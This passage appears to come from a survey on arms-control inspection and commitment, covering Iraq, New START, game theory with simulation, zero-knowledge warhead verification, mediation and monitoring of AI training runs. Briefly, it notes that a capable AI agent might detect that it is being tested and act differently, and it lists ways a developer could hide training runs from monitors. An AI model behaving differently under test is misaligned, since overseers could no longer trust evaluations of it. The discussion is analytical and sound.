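In the second row, any level of monitoring between 0.45 and 0.61 works. In the third, no level works, because inspections thorough enough to reassure A would expose B too much. The minimum level needed also rises from row to row, because the better A would do in a conflict, the less it concedes to B, and the more attractive arming becomes to B.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that inspection creates a new commitment problem. B could prove that it was not arming, and A would reward it for the proof, but A cannot commit to ignoring what else its inspectors learn. B therefore limits their access, which leaves A uncertain about B's weapons. If A could make that commitment, the two states in the model could always agree on sufficient monitoring, so hidden arming alone would not cause a war or an arms race.

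The severity of this trade-off between transparency and security depends on what the deal limits and what else is kept nearby. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, slow and few. Work on turning that material into a bomb is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

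### Iraq's inspectors and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end weapons programmes that were no longer active.

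A deal without inspections was impossible because American intelligence could not tell whether Iraq was cheating. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war. For years afterwards it also hid most of its biological programme, which was exposed only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Thorough inspections would have endangered Saddam himself. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was also supporting attempts to overthrow him. According to research by Gregory Koblentz (2018), on which Coe and Vaynman rely, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.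 Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces or the security office.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons. This inference fails in the weak-point example, because a country with nothing to gain from bluffing refuses inspection as readily as one that is bluffing. But some intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that Iraq might also be obstructing inspections to protect the regime.

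The usual explanation is instead that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. Koblentz finds no evidence for this account and a good deal against it. Other scholars, including Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, settled the matter at modest cost. This reply is only partly convincing, because Iraq's government had already fallen when the group did its work. Fear of exposure explains Iraq's later conduct better than its conduct in the early 1990s, when obstruction protected real programmes as well as the regime.

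### Warships, silos and mobile missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, but they did not agree to limit armies or air forces. The treaties did not provide for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on air and land forces would have required inspectors.

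Arms inspections were possible, since the Allies had carried them out in Germany after the First World War. Britain opposed them in the early 1930s because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". He was concerned partly about France, an ally that Britain had guaranteed against German attack, because inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

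A rival explanation is that governments tried to restrict offensive weapons while leaving themselves free to defend their territory. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal papers they examined. Delegates discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

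During the Cold War, both superpowers recognised the trade-off early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. In 1964, talks on freezing the number of missiles and bombers failed. The American plan required inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and that American officials privately did not want at their own factories. The SALT I agreement of 1972 succeeded without inspections because satellites could by then count missile silos and submarines. The negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting their launchers because satellites could not reliably detect the missiles themselves.

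Satellites had improved, but the balance of forces had also become more equal. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which gave Moscow another reason to refuse. The comparison fits the theory, but it cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from that of the more equal balance.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, depended on inspections because satellites could not reliably track missiles on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American factories working on stealth technology and radar. The final treaty allowed a narrower set of inspections, and inspectors used a scanner at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without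 revealing the design of a permitted one.

Soviet leaders also came to see less danger in being inspected. Some concluded that the generals were mainly trying to hide waste and disorder, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but of little use to an enemy. Inspections even offered Mikhail Gorbachev a way to gain more control over the military. His government may therefore have judged the risk to be small partly because it already wanted a deal, but it is hard to tell from the documents whether the judgment or the wish for a deal came first.

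Earlier studies attributed the scarcity of agreements to domestic politics, especially American hawks who doubted that the government could catch Soviet cheating. Coe and Vaynman answer that negotiators could have satisfied the hawks with stricter inspections if these had been safe. They also note that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that the Soviets would refuse. Public negotiating positions are therefore poor evidence of what either side feared, so the argument relies mainly on internal records.

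These records show that officials in several countries and periods considered the trade-off and acted on it, but not how often it was decisive. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending safer inspections would have prevented. Judging how severe the trade-off was also involves some hindsight, because historians looking for why a negotiation failed already know that it did.

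### Secrets that states choose to reveal

Governments sometimes show rivals what they could have kept hidden. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine when this makes sense in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), using American efforts to track Soviet submarines as their main case. As Holmes (2020) summarises their argument in *Article Review 145*, secrecy matters most in a crisis or war, when an enemy can quickly adapt to what it learns. In a long peacetime rivalry, a display of strength can attract allies and discourage opponents, and these political gains may outweigh the military advantage the government gives up.

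Holmes adds that a government can disclose selectively. It can show that a missile hits distant ships without revealing the sensors that guide it. He also warns that appearances can mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns in plain view, so they looked more formidable than better American ships, which stored their missiles inside the hull.

A government that chooses what to display can leave out its weaknesses, but inspectors may find them. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a state will reveal any information that helps it, with or without a deal, so inspectors mostly add information the state would have preferred to hide. Voluntary displays may correct an opponent's underestimate of a country's strength, but they are less useful for showing that the country has no forbidden weapons, because the opponent has no reason to trust a tour the country has arranged itself.

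### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and had allowed extensive on-site inspections. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two governments stopped the inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites under the circumstances.

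Putin's stated reason is what the security requirement predicts, since relations with the inspecting side had collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine. It was also an easy public justification, and he may have hoped to put pressure on Washington. Both governments said they kept to the numerical limits after 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). So for three years they had something close to a deal without inspections, in which each relied on its own intelligence.

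The trade-off explains the loss of the inspections better than the loss of the limits. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to take part. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin was still complaining about the delay in late September 2026. Blinova (2026), in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November that nuclear risks must be reduced. Any new treaty would still have to settle what inspectors may see in all three countries.

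### When one player can simulate the other

Inspection can reveal much more when the inspected party is a computer program, because anyone who has its code can run a copy and see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's exact action in advance and then choose the best response.

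In the main example, an investor has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company offers an AI assistant that would turn this into $150,000, and the investor and the company would each get $25,000 of the profit. But the company could have told the assistant to steal the whole $150,000, and the investor expects this and turns down the offer. Now suppose the investor can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a test environment and find out whether it would steal.

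This does not eliminate cheating. If the company were always honest, the investor would skip the test to save the fee, and the company would then want to cheat. In the equilibrium with simulation, the company cheats 7% of the time, while the investor runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts without checking. Blind trust earns the investor an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250, and testing earns the same amount, 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000. The company averages $25,000 whether it is honest or cheats, because cheating earns it $150,000 the one time in six that the investor doesn't test. Both sides do better than with no deal, but the equilibrium in which the investor walks away still exists.

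If the test cost only $1,000, the company would cheat just 1% of the time. The investor would still test five times in six, because at that rate the company gains nothing by cheating more often. Cheaper tests therefore reduce cheating here without leading to more testing.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could commit to a single action. Apart from certain games with ties, simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided it reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. The only obstacle in these games is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, and simulation removes most of that distrust.

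Simulation does harm when a player needs to be unpredictable. In a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, being simulated can never help a player. Suppose two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the second pays the first a dollar if the numbers match but collects a dollar otherwise. If the second player picks at random, it wins nine times in ten. If the first can simulate that choice at no cost, the first wins every time. The weak-point example has the same structure, because country 2 is safe only while country 1 has to guess between two sites.

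Inspection can also leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe a joint business that would be worth 100 to each partner. The second partner keeps its share in an account protected by a random four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means prison, so it does not try. If it could easily simulate its partner's choice, it would learn the password and take the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither makes the 100. The first partner would be better off if it could not simulate, just as country 1 would benefit from being unable to use what its inspectors learn.

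All these results assume a perfectly accurate simulation. In practice, the owner of a program might hand over false code or change the program after the test, and a capable AI agent might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A program might also use randomness that the other player cannot reproduce. That player would then learn the odds of each action but not which one the program will take.

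Hiding the final choice in this way protects the password, because a thief gains nothing from knowing that the owner picks letters at random. It also undermines trust, as *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows. In the paper's version of the investment game, honesty earns each side $20,000, while theft costs the investor $100,000. An investor who has already paid for the test will invest as long as the program is honest at least five times in six. The owner can therefore make the program honest only that often, so that the investment breaks even on average and the investor cannot recover the cost of the test. Knowing this, the investor does not pay for the test, and the deal collapses.

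Cooperation becomes possible again if the investor has a safer option, such as an account that yields less profit but limits how much the program can steal. If the program cannot tell which option the investor has chosen, its owner has to keep it honest roughly 88% of the time to make full trust the better choice. Both sides can then profit if the test is cheap enough.

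## Inspection that reveals only what the deal needs

In the weak-point example, country 2 turns inspectors away because a visit would reveal both how strong it is and which site country 1 could attack. Only its strength matters for dividing the territory. Partial disclosure means proving something true about one's type without revealing all of it. Here, country 2 would prove its strength while keeping the site secret.

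### Separating strength from the weak point

Suppose country 2 can do this. Country 1 still has to guess which site is vulnerable, so it does not attack. Its binding promise of 0.75 in return for proof of strength is again enough to get a strong country 2 to provide that proof. Country 1 can then treat silence as a sign of weakness and offer 0.1, which a weak country 2 accepts. Unraveling therefore reveals country 2's strength without revealing the vulnerable site, and the countries avoid war.

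DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) give a general condition for this in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. They assume that parties can prove any true statement about themselves and can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. Under these assumptions, an efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than under the others' harshest punishment is possible in equilibrium exactly when no type would gain by lying about the information that remains hidden after unraveling. Country 2 meets the condition because the offer it receives does not depend on where its weak point is. As far as DiGiovanni and Clifton know, it is an open question which games unravel far enough to meet the condition.

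In practice, evidence that a state is complying is often hard to separate from information an enemy could exploit. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that new instruments can reduce this problem if they offer "demonstrable control", meaning that the two states can limit what an instrument collects and the inspected state can check that the limit holds. But the inspecting state may have to explain how its instrument works, which it might prefer to keep secret. No instrument helps when the evidence of compliance is itself the information an enemy could exploit. For example, to prove that none of its bases holds a banned weapon, a state must reveal where the bases are, and an enemy could use those locations to choose targets.

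Computer programs raise a similar problem. If a neural network has no cleanly separated parts, its owner may be unable to show how it bargains without also revealing information an opponent could exploit.

Some parties hide the relevant fact even when they could prove it without revealing anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from Kovenock and colleagues in which two firms compete for a prize. Each firm privately values the prize at between 0 and 1, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and each bids half the square of that value. The two bids add up to 1/3 on average, which is half the prize's average value to the winner.

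### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

A treaty that limited nuclear warheads, rather than the missiles that carry them, would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead. Any measurement detailed enough to confirm this could also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers first tried information barriers, which are automated instruments that measure the object but display only whether it passes. Neither side could fully trust the electronics, because the host might have rigged them to pass a fake and the inspector might have rigged them to leak the measurement.

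In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in which the inspector's detectors never record the secret. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) set out the steps and tested the central idea in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*.

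A beam of neutrons passes through the object and strikes a set of detectors behind it. More neutrons get through some parts than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host privately preloads each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would block. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 with nothing in the way. If a genuine warhead lets 700 through to one detector and 1,000 through to another, the host preloads them with 500 and 200. If the inspected object is genuine, every detector reads about 1,200 after the inspection.

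The inspector learns nothing from this flat reading, because she would get the same one by pointing the beam at empty detectors. She can't learn anything from the random variation in the counts either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. A reading made up of 500 and 700 therefore varies around 1,200 as much as one made up of 200 and 1,000.

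If a fake lets 900 neutrons through where a genuine warhead would let 700 through, that detector reads 1,400 and the inspector rejects the item. She also learns something about what is inside from the uneven reading, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

A dishonest host could try to preload the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host must supply a preloaded set for every item, and the inspector decides at random which set to use with which item. One of the items is a reference warhead that the inspector already has reason to believe is genuine. Suppose there are ten items, and all except the reference warhead are fakes. The host's best plan is to prepare nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference warhead. This works only if the inspector happens to pair the reference warhead with its own set, which has a one in ten chance. If a mismatched item passes the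 test a tenth of the time, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test with new sets and a new random assignment cuts the probability to less than 0.04.

In their experiment, Philippe and colleagues used tubes of gel containing droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the detectors had no electronics to tamper with. A pattern of steel and aluminium cubes under a hood stood in for the warhead. The genuine pattern produced a flat reading, within the expected noise. The test easily detected a mirror image of the pattern, a version with an extra steel cube and a version with one missing. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a deviation as large as this swap did about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would need to repeat the test or collect more counts before accusing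 anyone.

The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show that the method is ready for a treaty. Secrecy depends on the host's accuracy. If an honest host preloads the detectors badly, the reading will not be flat and the inspector will learn something about the design. Small errors in the host's measurements could also reveal a little more with each inspection, although the host can shrink them by measuring for longer.

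### A mediator who keeps secrets

A third party can sometimes reduce the risk of war without physical evidence. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who hears from each side in confidence and then recommends a settlement that either side may reject. In the model, this mediator can be as effective as an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement, which sovereign states seldom grant. The mediator achieves this by not letting a strong side learn for certain that its opponent is weak.

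In a variation on the two-country example, each country is strong with probability 0.6, and neither knows the other's strength. War still lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. War is worth 0.4 to each country if they are evenly matched; otherwise it is worth 0.7 to the strong one and 0.1 to the weak one.

| What the third party does | Lowest chance of war |
|---|---|
| Proposes an even split in every case | 0.84 |
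| Tells each country what the other reported, then proposes terms | 0.30 |
| Recommends terms but keeps the reports secret | 0.20 |
| Imposes terms on countries that have agreed to arbitration | 0.20 |

A strong country rejects a routine even split because it expects 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52 from war. To do better, the third party needs honest reports, so a weak country must risk losing something if it claims to be strong. The third party can create this risk by sometimes letting the countries fight when both report that they are strong. The more a weak country can gain from a successful bluff, the more often the third party must let them fight.

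If a strong country knows that its opponent is weak, it will insist on 0.7. This makes bluffing so attractive that the third party must leave five sixths of the pairs in which both are strong to fight. A mediator who keeps the reports secret can do better. When one country is strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends a 0.7–0.3 division two thirds of the time and an even split otherwise. A strong country that receives an even split cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces, but the opponent is twice as likely to be strong as weak. War is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5 to it, the same as the even split, so it accepts.

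Strong countries now get only about 0.63 on average from weak ones. Since there is less to gain from bluffing, the mediator needs to abandon only five ninths of the strong pairs. An arbitrator could impose the 0.63 directly but would have to abandon just as many pairs, because it needs honest reports too.

The parties must trust the mediator to keep secrets. A weak country will not admit its weakness if it expects a leak, and states have reason to worry, since the CIA reportedly used the UN inspection teams in Iraq. The parties must also trust the mediator to choose at random as promised. Most awkwardly, the mediator must walk away from some pairs of strong countries even though both would accept an even split, because a mediator known for always trying once more would encourage weak countries to bluff.

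Direct talks offer no such confidentiality. In an earlier version of their work, from 2010, Hörner and colleagues found that mediation improves on direct talks when conflict is intense or the parties know little about each other. Keeping secrets helps here because an opponent's strength affects what a country can win by fighting. But hiding an opponent's resolve would not persuade a strong country to accept less, since resolve does not affect what that country can win.

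### Negotiating inside a sealed computer

An inventor looking for an investor has much the same problem as country 2. The investor will not pay for an invention without examining it, but after examining it could use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose in *NDAI Agreements* that software should negotiate the deal inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that nobody outside can read or alter what happens there.

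Each side gives instructions to its own AI agent, and the buyer also sets a spending limit. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller at the same time. If either declines, the environment deletes the invention and the record of the talks.

In the model, the agents split the gain from trade equally. If the seller could earn a fraction α of the invention's value without a deal, the price is (1 + α)/2 of that value. Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with investment and $400,000 without it. The price is then $700,000, and each side is $300,000 better off than if the seller had kept the invention secret.

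Stephenson and colleagues explain why the seller should not use a zero-knowledge proof to establish only a few selected facts about the invention. Those facts may not tell the buyer what the product is. A buyer who wants a forklift, for example, might accept proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol and end up with an elephant. Proof of a single fact can also give too much away. During the Second World War, just knowing that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes. If the buyer's agent can examine the whole invention in a sealed environment, it can work out which questions to ask, and what it learns stays inside unless there is a deal.

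The buyer must trust its agent to judge the invention and pay a sensible price, but the spending limit makes mistakes less damaging. In one calculation, the best possible invention is worth 1 and the seller receives 60% of the invention's value. Random pricing errors of up to 0.4 eliminate the buyer's average gain if there is no limit, but the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 0.6 with one. These figures assume that errors are unrelated to the invention's complexity, which may be optimistic.

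Both sides must also trust the hardware, and such hardware has weaknesses that attackers sometimes exploit. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers so that no single one can recover it. A group of k providers has no reason to collude if

(1 − p)ω/k ≤ pC,

where ω is the value of the secret, p is the chance that the group is caught, and C is the penalty. In their illustration, three of five providers would have to collude, they would be caught about 4.4% of the time, and the penalty would be $7.5 billion in lost business. The arrangement could then protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

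They admit that their assumptions are somewhat ad hoc. The results depend heavily on one of them, that collusion attracts more notice than separate break-ins would. If the chances of detecting each provider were independent, the group would be caught only about 1.5% of the time, and the limit would fall to about $340 million. For a more valuable secret, the seller could safely disclose only part of the invention.

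Country 2 could in principle use the same technique. A sealed computer could read its military records and report only "strong" or "weak", without revealing the weak point. But country 1 would still need a reason to believe the records were accurate.

### Is the item shown the one in use?

All these methods face an authenticity problem, because an inspector may carefully examine the wrong object. The neutron test shows only that the items match one another, so if the reference warhead is a fake, nine identical fakes will pass.

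Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspector should choose the reference from the warheads on missiles in active service. To defeat this method, a state would have to keep dummy warheads on many of its own missiles, which would weaken its forces. The inspector must then keep the chosen warhead under seal or observation so that nobody can swap it. Even a perfect comparison would reveal nothing about warheads the state had never declared.

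Keeping track of declared warheads is a separate task. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype in which states lock their records in a form they cannot later change without detection. They then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records comply with a treaty, without revealing sensitive operational details. Someone must still check that each record corresponds to a real warhead.

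DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a party that shares its code has to show that this code really governs its behaviour. Sharing the real code is risky, because the other side may be able to read private information from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code that holds private information, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment.

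A secure chip can help by certifying which program it is running, but the owner can still give the real decisions to another program on another machine or replace the certified program later. The invention sale avoids this problem because the environment that examines the invention also delivers it and already controls the money. Inspectors can get similar assurance about a warhead if they watch it continuously from the test until it is dismantled. An AI agent that will act for its owner for years is much harder to check because the inspection would have to last as long.

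### Monitoring the training of AI models

An agreement on AI development would combine several of these problems. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint technical body monitor it. The deal would give each country warning of what the other was doing without limiting what either could build. Daley assumes that both would want this, but a country that expected even a small lead to bring lasting dominance might prefer to keep its training runs secret.

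Large training runs are easier to find than many kinds of weapons work because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power and cooling. The chips could produce certified records of their use without revealing the details of the training. But the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a run had stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and what they were doing. Daley writes that "the signal and the secret travel together": the answers could also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work.

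Even very limited reports could reveal a lot over time. A long series might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, especially if an analyst combined it with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The other side could also store the data and re-examine it later with better AI tools. Daley argues that better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because states would restrict access for fear of what future tools might extract. The argument is plausible but untested, since the agreement is hypothetical.

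He proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture whether the approach would withstand a hostile state.

The authenticity problem also arises here. A certified record shows what a known chip has done, but does not cover chips in an undeclared data centre. A developer could also split a large run among several firms or countries. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. With more efficient training methods, a permitted run could produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch, and some models gain new abilities by using more computation after training.

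Governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismology gave them no way to determine how many inspections were enough. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators on AI would face similar arguments about how large a hidden training run they must be able to detect, and how reliably.

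Monitors would also have to detect a forbidden run in time. If they discover it only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other country has lost the warning it bargained for. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout training, and wants penalties, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access, to be agreed in advance.

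## Devices that bind parties to a deal

Monitoring can show that a party is keeping an agreement, but the party may still want to break it later. A commitment device removes the option to break the agreement or makes breaking it worse for that party than keeping it.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to its owner. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the owner the papers. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, so the owner cannot expect more than $16,000. The bet works only because the owner knows about it and the buyer cannot call it off.

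### Ways to bind oneself

The simplest way for a party to commit itself is to remove its other options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat. Removing options needs no outside help, but it works for few promises. A country can destroy its missiles, for example, but not its ability to build new ones.

A party can also post a bond, which means handing over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word. Rulers once gave relatives as hostages, as bonds of this kind. The bond must be worth more than the party would gain from a breach. In the earlier example, where the whole territory is worth 10, the rising country would gain 6.5 by breaking its promise after a year. Few third parties could hold a bond of that size, and the countries might not trust them to give it back.

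A party can bind itself by delegating the decision to someone else. A seller, for example, might hire an agent who has firm orders not to go below a certain price. For this to work, the other side normally has to know about the orders. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) cites an argument by Katz and Shapiro (1985) that secret instructions cannot really change the outcome of a game. Fershtman and Kalai (1993), however, found that they can under some assumptions.

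A party that stakes its reputation risks losing future deals if it cheats. That risk deters cheating well between firms that expect to trade for years, but poorly when a single breach could be decisive, as in a war.

Courts can enforce many kinds of promises, including those that depend on what the other side does, but no court has power over all governments. A computer program can sometimes take a court's place. It might hold deposits from both sides and pay them out automatically, but it needs reliable information about what each side did.

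All these devices tie a party's hands, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes from sinking costs. A leader ties her hands by making a public pledge that she would lose support for breaking. She sinks costs when, to show that she is serious, she spends money that she cannot recover whatever she does later.

Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking a promise. If it would also lose 12 in public support, it keeps the promise and loses no support. If it instead spends 12 in advance, it can't recover the money either way, so it still gains 10 by breaking the promise. The spending may convince others that the government cares about the issue, but it does not bind the government to its promise. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, as in the first case, than by sinking costs, as in the second, even though tying hands creates a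 greater risk of war.

### Why a one-sided promise fails

Even a perfectly reliable device can fail to produce a deal if it binds only one party. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
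| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Each gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. If player 1 binds itself to cooperate, player 2 still defects, because it gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Player 1 then gets 0, instead of the 1 it would have got without the device. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) notes that unconditional commitments improve the outcome of some other games, but that none leads to mutual cooperation in this one.

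A conditional commitment can solve the problem by making one party's action depend on what the other has committed to. Suppose each player can sign a contract that binds it to cooperate if the other player signs too, and to defect otherwise. If player 1 has signed, player 2 gets 3 by signing and at most 1 by refusing. Signing carries no risk, because a player who signs alone will defect.

### Promises that refer to each other

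The contract works because both players sign the same document. If they write separate promises, the two may be impossible to carry out together. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers who each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same difficulty. If both players promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting, so the promises do not determine the outcome. If one player promises to match the other's choice and the second promises to do the opposite of the first, they cannot both keep their promises.

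Nigel Howard (1971) avoided such circles with an infinite series of commitments, in which each level responds only to the level below. In Kalai and colleagues' simpler solution, a device can respond to the device the other player has chosen, but not to the action that device ends up taking. For example, the retailers could each post a price of $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the competitor's posted price. Both would then sell at $450.

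They also give the example of a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can negotiate alone, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. With the payoffs used above, a spouse can expect the following.

| One spouse's choice | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates alone | Other is aggressive alone |
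|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Be aggressive alone | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is at least as good a choice as any other type, whichever type the other spouse hires, so both spouses can hire one and reach a friendly settlement. This reasoning is not circular, because each lawyer responds to the other's known type and not to what the other does in the negotiation.

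### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can work in any two-player game with a finite number of actions. A player's punishment payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to, whatever they do. For each game, Kalai and colleagues construct a single set of devices such that every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least their punishment payoffs results from some equilibrium of the game with devices.

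Game theorists call such results folk theorems because many of them knew the original version, for endlessly repeated games, before anyone published it. With commitment devices, players can achieve in one round what would otherwise require long repetition. The devices are also voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game. The other player's device then cannot detect which action the first player has chosen.

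The proof has to cover games in which one player must give way. In one example, two players decide whether to fight over a prize. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Each player's punishment payoff is 2, because a player can always get at least that much by fighting. The players could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who gives way, but they need a coin that neither can rig.

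The devices provide one. Each player submits three things: a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole number from the sum, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Player 1 wins the prize if the result is below 0.5, and player 2 wins it otherwise. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot improve its odds. If the plans differ, both players carry out their fallback action, which here is to fight. A player who rejects the plan therefore gets no more than 2.

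The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not which one the players will reach. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma with devices, and players must settle on the same plan out of a huge number. Kalai and colleagues think that people who can talk first are fairly likely to agree on one, as they usually do when they sign a contract. They also acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructions that may not be natural in real life.

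A binding deal can also harm people outside it. If every retailer promises to match its competitors' prices, none can win customers by cutting prices, so all can charge what a monopolist would.

### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a more concrete device in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

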